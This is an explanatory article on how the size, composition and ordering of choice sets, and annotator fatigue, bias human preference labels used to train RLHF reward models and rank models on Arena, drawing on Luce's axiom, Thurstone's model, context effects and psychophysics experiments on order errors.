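# How the size and ordering of a choice set bias human preference labels

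## How preference labels are collected and where bias can enter

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human opinion, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads two or more responses to the same request and records which is better, and the company uses many thousands of these records to steer the model toward the kind of answer people chose. Developers use RLHF for qualities that no simple rule can test, such as whether a story is fun to read. Each record is a *preference label*, and the person who gives it, paid or volunteer, is an *annotator*. The responses that the annotator sees together are the *choice set*, and K is the number of responses in it.

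A label that developers treat as information about the responses may also depend on the order in which they appeared, whether a third response was shown beside them, and whether the annotator was at the end of a long shift. Psychologists, pollsters and marketing researchers have studied such effects for decades using other material, but direct experiments on people who label AI responses are scarce. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls the design of labelling screens more of an art than a science, and lists as open questions how to measure an interface's effect on the data and how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences.

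### One label, from prompt to reward

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how preference labels were collected for a dataset that NVIDIA released openly. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses to it from language models. They first scored each response on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked both as invalid. They could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder for small differences. Each preference was recorded as a number from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with zero left out.

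Three to five annotators judge each pair independently. If four of them record −1, 1, 2 and 2, the team keeps the three scores closest to one another (1, 2 and 2) and rounds their mean to 2, which means Response 2 is better. The final label does not reflect the dissenting −1. The team also discarded the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest scores were more than two points apart, and then the 22% of the remainder whose rounded mean was zero. That left 7,118 labelled pairs.

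These labels train a *reward model*, a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. The link between scores and choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

With a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.69, so annotators should choose A about 69% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

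Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. For each label, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice, and adjusts the model to reduce it. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B, so the less expected label changes the scores more. According to Lambert, most developers keep only which response the annotator chose, not how strongly they preferred it. But the strength can help. When Wang and colleagues multiplied each penalty by the recorded strength, accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 91.5% to 92.7%.

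The reward model then replaces the annotator. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. People don't see most of these responses, so any quirks the reward model learned from the labels pass to the chatbot unchecked.

### Rankings, sliders and public votes

Asking about two responses at a time is slow, so OpenAI used larger sets for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed their annotators between four and nine responses to each prompt. The annotators, about 40 contractors, first rated each response separately from 1 to 7 and then ranked the whole set from best to worst. They were encouraged to use ties when two responses seemed equally good.

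A Bradley-Terry reward model needs pairs, so Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. If an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, that order implies that A beats B, C and D, that B beats C and D, and that C beats D, which makes six pairs. In general, a ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 36 for a set of nine. This takes less work than labeling each pair separately, but the 36 pairs are far from 36 separate opinions. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training labels too closely and predicted new ones worse. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing the penalty by the number of pairs. The fix handles the repetition but doesn't correct mistakes in the ranking itself, and a response ranked three places too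 high puts three wrong pairs into the data.

Rating responses on a slider gives more information than ranking them, because a ranking can always be derived from the scores. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who typed their own prompts and saw up to four responses on one screen, each from a different model. They rated every response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. The conversation then continued with only the top-rated model, and at each later turn the participant rated two new responses from it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating this way is harder and produces noisier answers.

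The fourth format has the most participants and the least supervision. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users in roughly the first nine months. The site uses the votes to rank models rather than to train a reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models instead of single responses, finds the scores that best fit all the votes, and publishes them as a leaderboard.

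Most publicly known preference collection still uses pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same seven options on more than 40,000 samples, with over 6,400 annotators. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still collects one vote between two anonymous models, according to its *How It Works* page. Its *FAQ* states that the votes are still used to compute a Bradley-Terry rating and that votes cast after the names are known don't count. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the site's annualized revenue from paid evaluation at $100 million.

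Sets of four are common in research. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had people pick their favourite of four responses and released 233,319 comparisons. A single pick from four yields three pairs, each with the winner over one of the others, but leaves the order of the other three unknown. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, showed them responses from four models side by side in random positions, and collected a first choice, a full ranking and slider ratings from the same people. InstructGPT used rankings of up to nine responses, but sets that large now seem uncommon. Zhang and colleagues describe candidate sets as typically holding four responses at most.

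Much less is known about what the big companies do in private. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists for annotation even though they had the strongest models, and Lambert puts the price of a fairly small labeling contract at about $500,000. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

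### Four influences that are easy to confuse

A response may win more often on one screen than on another for at least four different reasons, which call for different remedies. People tend to group these reasons together as "order effects" or "context".

*Set size* is K, the number of responses shown to the annotator. Responses in HelpSteer3-Preference average 1,695 characters. At that length, an annotator who compares two responses reads about 3,400 characters, while one who ranks nine reads more than 15,000 and has to remember the early ones while reading the later ones. Some annotators will presumably stop at an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Set size can also vary for technical reasons. In PRISM, the software dropped any model that failed or took longer than 30 seconds, so some participants saw fewer than four responses.

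*Set composition* refers to which responses are in the set, with K held fixed. It can affect labels in two ways. The first is that annotators can't choose a response they aren't shown. Zhang and colleagues tested this on everyday prompts, using a language model to sort responses by the values they expressed. When models generated four responses in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values, such as religious ones. Requesting four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%. An annotator with traditional values who gets an ordinary set still produces a label, but it records a preference among answers the annotator may not much like. The second is a *context effect*, in which a third response may change how two others compare, for instance by making one of them look moderate.

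*Position* is where a response appears in the set: left or right, top or bottom, early or late. A *position effect* is a change in a response's chance of being chosen that comes from its position alone. It is easy to mistake for an effect of composition. Wang and colleagues found a small preference for Response 2 in HelpSteer2-Preference. They noted that annotators might favour the response they read last, or that stronger models might have supplied Response 2 more often.

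*Place in the session* is the position of a whole set among those an annotator labels. Earlier sets may have shifted the annotator's standard of comparison (a *sequence effect*) or worn the annotator out (*fatigue*). PRISM participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the task. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep to 50 words or fewer, partly to limit fatigue. Arena visitors can vote as many times as they like, and the site draws new models after every vote, even within one chat.

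In real data these influences often change together. Between the first and second turns of a PRISM conversation, K falls from as many as four to two, the responses come from one model instead of several, and the participant is further into the session. Kirk and colleagues found that on later turns the scores were closer together and the responses were more alike in style and content. Composition is the natural explanation for the closer scores, but the design can't rule out that people spread their scores less when they see two sliders instead of four, or that they had begun to tire. An experimenter would have to vary one influence and hold the other three constant to separate their effects.

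### Random error and systematic bias

Annotators often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw labels had an agreement score of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in taste, which are not errors. Some is *random error*, such as a misread sentence, a misclick, or an arbitrary choice between two equally good answers. Random error doesn't favour any response, so it averages out over many labels. If 100 annotators choose between two equally good responses, the share that picks A will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points. With 10,000 annotators, the difference will typically be about half a point.

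Random labeling errors make a preference look weaker than it is, even when averaged over many labels. If 75% of annotators prefer response A but one label in ten flips at random, the recorded share for A settles at 70%, however many labels the developer buys. A still comes out ahead, but the reward model learns too small a gap between the two responses.

*Systematic bias* pushes labels in the same direction each time. Suppose again that two responses are equally good, but annotators pick whichever comes first 55% of the time. If A always comes first, its share settles at 55%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.2 in A's favour where there is none. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Showing A first in half the tasks and second in the other half, which experimenters call *counterbalancing*, cancels the bias. This works because a designer can change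 the order without changing the responses. A bias that comes from the size of the set, or from what the set leaves out, is present in every order, so shuffling won't remove it.

Agreement among annotators doesn't prove that their labels are unbiased. Wang and colleagues raised their agreement score from 0.49 to 0.88 by dropping outliers and split decisions, which is a sensible defence against carelessness. But if three annotators all see the same response second and lean slightly toward it for that reason, the filter keeps their label because they agree.

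A small bias matters more when models are closely ranked, and the scores at the top of Arena's text leaderboard are very close. In the week to 6 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, give or take 5, from 27,189 votes, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the rankings. Second place had 1505, and all of the top ten had at least 1492. If the scores work like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 15-point lead means that the first model should beat the tenth about 52 times in 100. A bias of two votes in a hundred for or against a particular model would be as large as that lead, and the 5-point margin would not account for it because it covers only random error.

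## What choice theory predicts when the set or its order changes

Reward models and leaderboards give each response or model a single score, which stays the same whatever alternatives it is compared with. This practice rests on an assumption about human choice that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. If the assumption held exactly, a label from a set of nine would mean the same as a label from a pair, and developers could pool the two. Critics found exceptions within a year, but these are regular enough that theorists can often predict which sets will violate the assumption.

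### Luce's axiom and the Plackett-Luce formula

Under *Luce's axiom*, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the choice set. An equivalent version gives every option a positive number, its worth v. The chance of choosing option i from a set is its share of the total worth:

P(i) = v_i / (sum of the worths in the set)

*Decision4Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, illustrates the rule with three options that have worths of 2, 1 and 1. The first option wins half the time, and two-thirds of the time if the third is removed. In both cases it wins twice as often as the second.

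Luce described choice in stages. In the notation of *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020), p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A), where B is a smaller set inside A that contains a. The chance of choosing a from A is the chance of choosing something in B, times the chance of choosing a when only B is offered. In the example, the chance of choosing one of the first two options is 3/4, and the chance of choosing the first over the second is 2/3, so the chance of choosing the first from the full set is 1/2, as before. Luce proved that if no probability is zero, choices follow this rule exactly when the options can be given worths like those above.

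The Bradley-Terry formula is the same rule for two options, with each score equal to the logarithm of a worth. *Prism-1* (2026) notes that the axiom also underlies the multinomial logit, economists' standard model of choice among several products. For rankings, the *Plackett-Luce model* applies the rule repeatedly. The annotator picks the best option, then the best of the remainder, and so on. With worths of 2, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, the order A, B, C has probability 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. The other orders that put A above B are A, C, B (1/4) and C, A, B (1/6). The three probabilities add up to 2/3, which is also A's chance of beating B in a pair. So if people ranked this way, OpenAI's method of splitting rankings into pairs would introduce no bias.

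Many datasets contain only pairs, so researchers can't check directly whether a third option changes the odds. They can still test Luce's product rule, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. Under this rule, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example involved two recordings of the same piece of music, but later writers used buses instead. Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Nested logit*, work through the shares. A city's commuters can take a car or a blue bus, the trips take equally long, and half choose each. The city then adds red buses that differ from the blue ones only in color. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus even, and the two buses are equally likely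 to be chosen, so the predicted shares are one-third each. Public transport's predicted share of trips therefore rises from 50% to 67%. Common sense suggests that the car would keep its half and the buses would take a quarter each, which doubles the odds of the car against the blue bus.

Near-copies can even change which option is chosen most often. Kohli and Jedidi, in *Error Theory*, describe a person who chooses A over B more than half the time. Adding copies of A may split A's share and leave B's unchanged. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. With a near-copy of A added, the shares may become 30% for A, 30% for the copy and 40% for B. If annotators pick only a favourite, and the software records it as beating each of the others, 40% of annotators produce a record of B beating A and 30% produce one of A beating B. B then wins 57% of the recorded comparisons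 between the two. A full ranking would avoid this error, because the 60% who prefer A would still place it above B.

Kohli and Jedidi list five experiments published between 1958 and 1969 that found violations of this sort. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023), a mathematics paper that uses Luce's model, mentions "widespread dissatisfaction" with the axiom. The model is still used largely because it is simple and needs little data.

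### Noise that similar options share

A theory older than Luce's can fix the bus problem. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed score plus a random part that varies from one occasion to the next, and that a person picks the option with the highest total. He assumed that the random parts follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that Thurstone's theory becomes Luce's if the random parts are independent and follow a slightly lopsided curve called the double exponential. For pairs, even the normal version gives almost the same predictions as Luce's theory.

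The independence assumption fails for the buses. Someone who dislikes buses today dislikes both colours, so the random parts of the two buses' utilities rise and fall together. When both are high, the person takes a bus whether there is one or two, and when both are low, the person takes the car. A second bus therefore takes most of its riders from the first.

In a pair the same correlation has a different effect. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, write the normal version as

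P(i beats j) = Φ( (s_i − s_j) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, σ is the size of the noise and ρ is the correlation between the two random parts. The shared noise cancels when a person compares the two options, and less noise remains to hide the difference. With a score gap of 0.5 and σ = 1, the better option wins 64% of the time if ρ is 0 and 79% if ρ is 0.8. Two drafts that differ in a single paragraph are an everyday case. Readers may disagree about whether they like that sort of essay at all, yet mostly agree on which paragraph is better.

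The *nested logit* groups similar options into nests and captures both effects with one parameter per nest, λ, which lies between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 means that the options in the nest are no more alike than any others. Within a nest, the model divides score gaps by λ, so a smaller λ makes the higher-scoring option more likely to be chosen. Between nests, the model treats two equally good copies as a single option whose score is higher by λ × ln 2, about 0.69 × λ. Bierlaire gives the correlation within a nest as 1 − λ². The table applies these formulas to buses and a car that are all equally attractive, then to two near-copies whose scores differ by 0.4.

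| λ | Correlation within the nest | Car's share | Each bus's share | Better near-copy wins in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Luce's axiom) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41% | 29% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 46% | 27% | 83% |
| near 0 | near 1 | 50% | 25% | near 100% |

AI developers often compare near-copies, as when they test a new version of a model against the old one. Many preference datasets also pair two responses that one model wrote to the same prompt. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes on Arena were more decisive between related models, and they hypothesize that reward models may misjudge gaps between responses from near-copies. If so, a given score gap would reflect a smaller difference in quality when the labels compared near-copies than when they compared very different responses.

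### Context effects and regularity

The bus example is the best-known case of the *similarity effect*. A new option that resembles A takes its share mainly from A, so A's share falls relative to B's. Researchers have named two other main context effects.

In the *attraction effect*, adding a decoy that is plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B makes A more popular. Chen and Mišić (2019), in *Decision Forest*, retell an example in which 100 MIT students chose between subscriptions to *The Economist*. When the options were web access for $59 and print plus web for $125, 32 students chose print plus web. When print alone was added for $125, nobody chose it, but 84 chose print plus web. The odds of choosing print plus web over web alone rose from about 1:2 to more than 5:1.

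The *compromise effect* is a tendency to favour the middle option in a set. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, defines it using two sets that both contain options X and Y. A more extreme third option makes X the middle choice in one set and Y the middle choice in the other. The effect occurs when X and Y each have a larger share in the set where they are the middle choice. For example, a 400-word response might look long beside a 100-word one, but moderate once a 1,500-word response is added.

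All three effects break Luce's axiom, because in each one changing a third option changes the odds between the other two. They differ on a weaker requirement called *regularity*, under which adding an option never raises the share of another. The similarity effect satisfies it, because the car keeps at most the half it started with. The attraction effect in its strong form, as in the *Economist* example, violates it. The compromise effect may or may not violate it. Suppose X and Y split the choices evenly, and adding an extreme third option leaves X with 45%, Y with 35% and the new option with 20%. X has gained on Y, which breaks the axiom, but neither share has grown, so regularity holds. If X had risen to 55%, regularity would have failed too.

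Thurstone's approach cannot explain violations of regularity. Chen and Mišić note that every *random-utility model*, meaning any model in which people choose the option with the highest momentary appeal, satisfies regularity. If A has the highest appeal in a set of three, it still does after a rival is removed, so removing a rival can never make A less likely to be chosen. This holds however the random parts of the options' appeal are correlated. The nested logit can therefore explain why near-copies split votes, but not why a decoy helps the option it resembles.

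Psychologists explain decoy effects by how people compare options. Simonson and Tversky argue that an option gains appeal when the rest of the set makes its trade-offs look favourable, and loses appeal when it is at an extreme. It is less clear whether people can compare AI responses this way, since few responses differ on two clear scales like price and capacity. Brendl (2023) reports in *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli* that the decoy effect reversed when options differed in kind, such as colour, instead of amount.

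A standard reward model cannot represent any of these effects because it scores each response separately. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, built models whose scores depend on the rest of the set. In their simplest version, an item's score is the average support it gets from the other items. With suitable numbers, a ranks above b when c is the third item, and b ranks above a when d is. A conventional reward model trained on both rankings would have to use one order for a and b, which would depend on how often c and d appear in the data.

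### Three ways position can affect a choice

The choice models described so far do not depend on where an option appears. Theorists have added position in several ways, three of which matter here because they call for different remedies.

One way to model order effects is with a *slot bonus*, an amount b that a favoured slot adds to the score of whichever response occupies it. Suppose the first slot is favoured and response A's score is d higher than response B's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins with probability σ(d + b) when it comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). *Decision4Rec* models the same effect by multiplying each option's worth by a factor for its slot. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) instead adds a fixed amount to the worth of a highlighted option, which helps weak options more. For example, an extra 0.5 raises a worth of 2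 by a quarter but doubles a worth of 0.5.

People may also not read every option. In *Attention Overload* (2021), a person reads down a list, stops somewhere, and takes the best option so far. An option's share of choices is the sum, over all stopping points, of the chance of stopping there times the chance that the option is the best of those read by then. Position doesn't change anyone's preferences in this model, but it puts later options at a disadvantage because fewer people reach them. Satisficing is similar, except that the stopping point depends on how good the options are. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016) contrasts satisficing with fully rational choice, in which the order of the list has no effect.

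People may also *lapse* and click a slot without regard to its content. Bakshi and colleagues fitted AI judges' choices with a model that combines a slot bonus with a small probability ε of choosing a slot at random. Lapses can also favour one slot, as when a bored annotator keeps clicking the left-hand button.

With two responses, some of these models are impossible to tell apart. Suppose the better response leads by 0.4, and one annotator in ten never reads the second response and picks the first. The better response then wins 63.9% of the time when it comes first and 53.9% when it comes second. These percentages are the same if everyone reads both responses but one annotator in ten picks the first regardless.

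Comparisons in which one response is clearly better can distinguish a bonus for the first slot from a lapse onto it. When two responses are equally good, a bonus of 0.2 and a 10% lapse both give the first one 55% of the choices. But if the first response trails by 4 points, it would normally win about 2% of the time, and it still wins about 2% with the bonus but about 12% with the lapse, because annotators who lapse choose the first response regardless of its quality.

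Larger sets help separate lapses from early stopping. If people lapse onto the first of three slots, the second and third remain equal, whereas if they stop early, the third does worse than the second. But a model with a separate bonus for each slot can fit either pattern at a single quality gap, so the most useful data would include the same responses in every order, in sets of at least two sizes and with quality gaps from trivial to obvious, and would record each response's position. Scrolling logs would also help, since a reader who never reached the third response can't have weighed it.

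### What random order fixes and what it leaves

Most careful collection projects shuffle the responses. Under the slot-bonus model, it is possible to work out exactly what this achieves. The better response is in the favoured slot half the time, so on average it wins with probability

½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

For two equally good responses d is zero. Because σ(b) and σ(−b) always add up to 1, the average is exactly 50%. The tilt toward one slot has gone. For unequal responses, the same expression can be rewritten as

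½ + ½ × sinh(d) / (cosh(d) + cosh(b))

where sinh(d) is half of e^d − e^(−d) and cosh(b) is half of e^b + e^(−b). The bonus enters only through cosh(b), which is the same for a bonus to the left slot as for an equal bonus to the right. It is smallest when b is zero and grows in both directions. Any bonus therefore pulls the result toward 50%, but none can push it past 50%, so the better response stays ahead. The table gives the results for a true gap of 0.4. Its last column is the gap that a Bradley-Terry model would infer from the shuffled labels.

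| Slot bonus b | Wins in favoured slot | Wins in other slot | Wins in random order | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 64.6% | 55.0% | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 80.2% | 35.4% | 57.8% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 16.8% | 54.2% | 0.17 |

A small position bonus has almost no effect after shuffling. At b = 0.2, it lowers the better response's share of choices by a tenth of a percentage point, whereas always showing the better response in the disfavoured slot would lower that share by nearly five points and halve the inferred gap. With shuffling, the reduction grows roughly with the square of b while b is small, so a large bonus still matters. At b = 1, the typical annotator chooses the worse response whenever it is in the favoured slot.

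Developers can't ignore the shrinkage, because it varies between pairs. If it were the same for every pair, it would only multiply all the scores by a constant, which leaves their order unchanged. At b = 1, a gap of 0.4 shrinks by about 21% and a gap of 3 by about 13%. Lapses shrink large gaps more than small ones. In random order, a 10% lapse rate shrinks a gap of 0.4 by about a tenth and a gap of 4 by about a third, because even the best response can't win more than 95% of the time. Position may also influence some pairs more than others, for example if people rely on it more when both responses are long. Those pairs would then look closer than they are, and shuffling wouldn't reveal it. A developer who has stored the order can estimate b from the labels and correct for it.

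Lapses can also interfere with tests for context effects, even in shuffled data. In a set of three, lapses pull each option's share toward one-third, which changes the odds between unequal options even if careful readers obey Luce's axiom. To guard against this when testing whether near-copies split votes, Bakshi and colleagues compared the effect of adding a near-copy with that of adding an unrelated response of about the same strength.

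### What pairs cannot reveal

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied Thurstone's normal model with any pattern of correlations between options. They proved that for three or more options, infinitely many patterns predict exactly the same result for every pair, so more pairwise labels can't narrow them down.

In the simplest case, the options are equally attractive on average, so every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations between them. A car and two near-identical buses therefore produce the same pairwise data as a car, a bus and a bicycle that have nothing in common. Only a choice from all three options distinguishes the two sets, because people choose the car nearly half the time from the first set and a third of the time from the second.

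Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices are also sufficient to determine both the average scores and the correlations. The proof starts by recovering the probability of each full ranking of three options i, j and k. Option j beats k either when j is the best of the three or when i comes first, j second and k third. Subtracting the probability that j is best from the probability that j beats k therefore gives the probability of the ranking i, j, k. The probabilities of all six possible rankings determine the shape of the underlying distribution. Yellott had proved a similar result in 1977, showing that choices from pairs alone cannot identify the double exponential as the noise distribution behind Luce's axiom, but choices from pairs and triples together can.

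In simulations, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues had models predict a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. When the options had equal average appeal and strong correlations, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while the same kind of model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. On real ratings of sushi, jokes and films, best-of-three training beat pairwise training by only up to five percentage points. It also barely improved on an ordinary model that ignores correlations, because some items were more popular overall than others.

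Correlations mattered more for deciding what to offer. The ordinary model's best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and regular tuna, the two safest items, which appeal to much the same people. For the model trained on triples, the best menu was sea urchin and tuna. Sea urchin divides people, but it appeals to those who don't like tuna.

This is the best theoretical argument for showing annotators more than two responses. But the number of choices needed grows at least with the square of the number of options, and in preference labelling every prompt brings new options. The theorems also assume that people read all three options with equal care and that position has no effect. If a third response makes annotators skim, it adds distortion as well as information, and the proof doesn't show which is larger.

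### When annotators miss the difference

A 50-50 split can mean that two responses are equally good. It can also mean that one is much better but few annotators noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates the two with a small change to Bradley-Terry:

log-odds of a choice = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the gap an annotator would find after weighing all the relevant evidence. The attention multiplier β is the fraction of that gap that affects the choice in practice, and the default η covers influences unrelated to quality, including order. A slot bonus is one kind of default. If Δ is 0.4 and β is 1, the better response wins 60% of the time. The same is true if Δ is 4 and β is 0.1, as might happen when a fluent answer contains a serious error that takes ten minutes to check. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 0.4 in both cases.

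Unequal attention across pairs can reverse a ranking, whereas equal attention would do little harm because it would rescale all the scores together. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose A over B and A over C 52.5% of the time each, and B over C 62.2% of the time. The majority is right in every pair, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results. The closest fit gives A about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. B ranks first because annotators could easily see its advantage over C, but not A's larger advantage over C.

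More labels do not solve this. Xing proves that if defaults and attention can differ from pair to pair, any scores can fit the same choices, given suitable defaults. Even in the easier case with no defaults and known attention, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as 1/β², so halving the attention β quadruples it. By this account, a hundred careful comparisons may be more useful than several hundred hasty ones.

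Xing looks for the missing information in how people choose. In an existing experiment, 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true gap in closeness was known each time. Some participants were six times as sensitive to the gap as others. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about the size of the gap, but response times carried some information about its size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with about the same advantage in being chosen as a full step of true closeness, though people may look longer at what they are already about to choose. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, so the experiment supports the model's components more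 than its application to AI labels.

For AI data, Xing reports that a single score per model fits Arena votes worse than chance would explain, but notes that pooling different prompts and voters could cause the same misfit. Votes between near-copies are a harder test. Bakshi and colleagues argue that limited attention should make near-copies look closer than they are, because their differences are hard to spot, whereas Arena votes between them are unusually decisive. Shared noise predicts this decisiveness directly. Xing's model can explain it only if near-copies get a high β, which is plausible when two responses differ in only one visible respect, but much less so when the difference is a buried error.

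## Laboratory experiments on position within a set

Slot bonuses and lapses can favour any position, so theory alone doesn't predict whether the first or the last option gains. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory since 1860, at first with weights and tones and later with wine, paintings and chewing gum. Almost none of these experiments used AI responses.

### Errors of order where the right answer is known

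Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities, has an advantage over research on preferences because the experimenter knows which stimulus is really heavier or louder. Its founder, Gustav Fechner, noticed that people who compare two equal stimuli one after the other tend to judge one of them as greater, which is called the *time-order error*. The corresponding error for stimuli placed side by side is the *space-order error*. Researchers have since found time-order errors for heaviness, loudness, duration and brightness, among others. People overestimate the second stimulus more often than the first. In *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Discrimination of Brightness and Size*, the errors changed in size and direction as the stimuli became stronger or further apart.

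Many laboratories now use *two-alternative forced choice* (2AFC) tasks, in which observers can favour one position over the other. In one such task, a faint flash appears in one of two short intervals and the observer must say which. UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a university teaching page, describes these tasks as inherently less prone to bias than asking whether there was a flash at all. The format removes the effect of a preference for saying "yes", but observers may still prefer to say "first". Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures* and found that the task was not free of bias. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also reanalysed published data in *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) and called the order effects "strong and prevalent".

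*Signal detection theory* separates this bias from sensitivity, the observer's ability to tell the intervals apart. It adds a cutoff to Thurstone's noisy comparison, so that the observer answers "first" if the first impression minus the second is above the cutoff. Suppose an observer is right 80% of the time when the flash comes first and 60% when it comes second. On a normal curve, these percentages correspond to 0.84 and 0.25 standard deviations. Their average, 0.55, measures sensitivity, and half their difference, 0.29, measures how far the cutoff is from zero. With the cutoff at zero, the observer would be right 71% of the time in either order.

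The same cutoff biases answers most when the stimuli are nearly equal, because a small bias changes the answer only when the evidence is nearly balanced. If the two intervals are identical, this observer says "first" 62% of the time. If the flash is bright enough to put the impressions three standard deviations apart, the observer is right more than 99% of the time, whether the flash comes first or second.

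García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana explain the bias differently in *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010). They assume that observers can't decide when the difference is close to zero, so they guess. If an observer can't decide between identical intervals on 40% of trials and guesses "first" on four-fifths of those, "first" gets 30% + 32% = 62% of the answers, the same as with the shifted cutoff. Unlike a lapse, such a guess almost never happens when the difference is obvious. They also had observers mark their guesses, and the bias disappeared when those trials were excluded. If annotators behave the same way, a screen that forbids ties, like the one used for HelpSteer2-Preference, may produce a position effect when annotators have no preference.

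Observers can also learn a bias from the task. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects in multialternative detection tasks*, note that if a stimulus appears more often in one location, observers can start to favour that location within a few trials. Similarly, if the stronger model usually supplies the second response in an annotation project, annotators could learn to expect the better answer there. Showing the responses in random order prevents this, but swapping them only in the analysis would not, because the annotators would already have learned the bias.

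### Identical stockings and identical wine

Preferences have no correct answer, so researchers often test for position effects by making all the options identical. Any reliable departure from an even split must then come from position. In the 1970s, Nisbett and Wilson used four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, as *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people described differences that did not exist. The result is usually classed as a recency effect, but people who look from left to right see the rightmost pair last, so it could also be a preference for the right-hand end.

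Wu found a similar lack of insight with AI responses. Fifty online participants chose between two responses shown side by side and then explained their choice. In four of each participant's trials, the explanation page showed the rejected response as if they had chosen it, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. Wu did not vary position, but the result suggests that developers can't detect position effects by asking annotators for their reasons.

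Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) reported the most detailed study of set size in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*. They recruited 142 people in Ontario, with an average age of about 26, and told them they would taste different local wines of one grape variety. In fact, each person's samples all came from the same wine. Each person tasted two, three, four or five samples, spending about 25 seconds on each with ten seconds between them, and then named a favourite.

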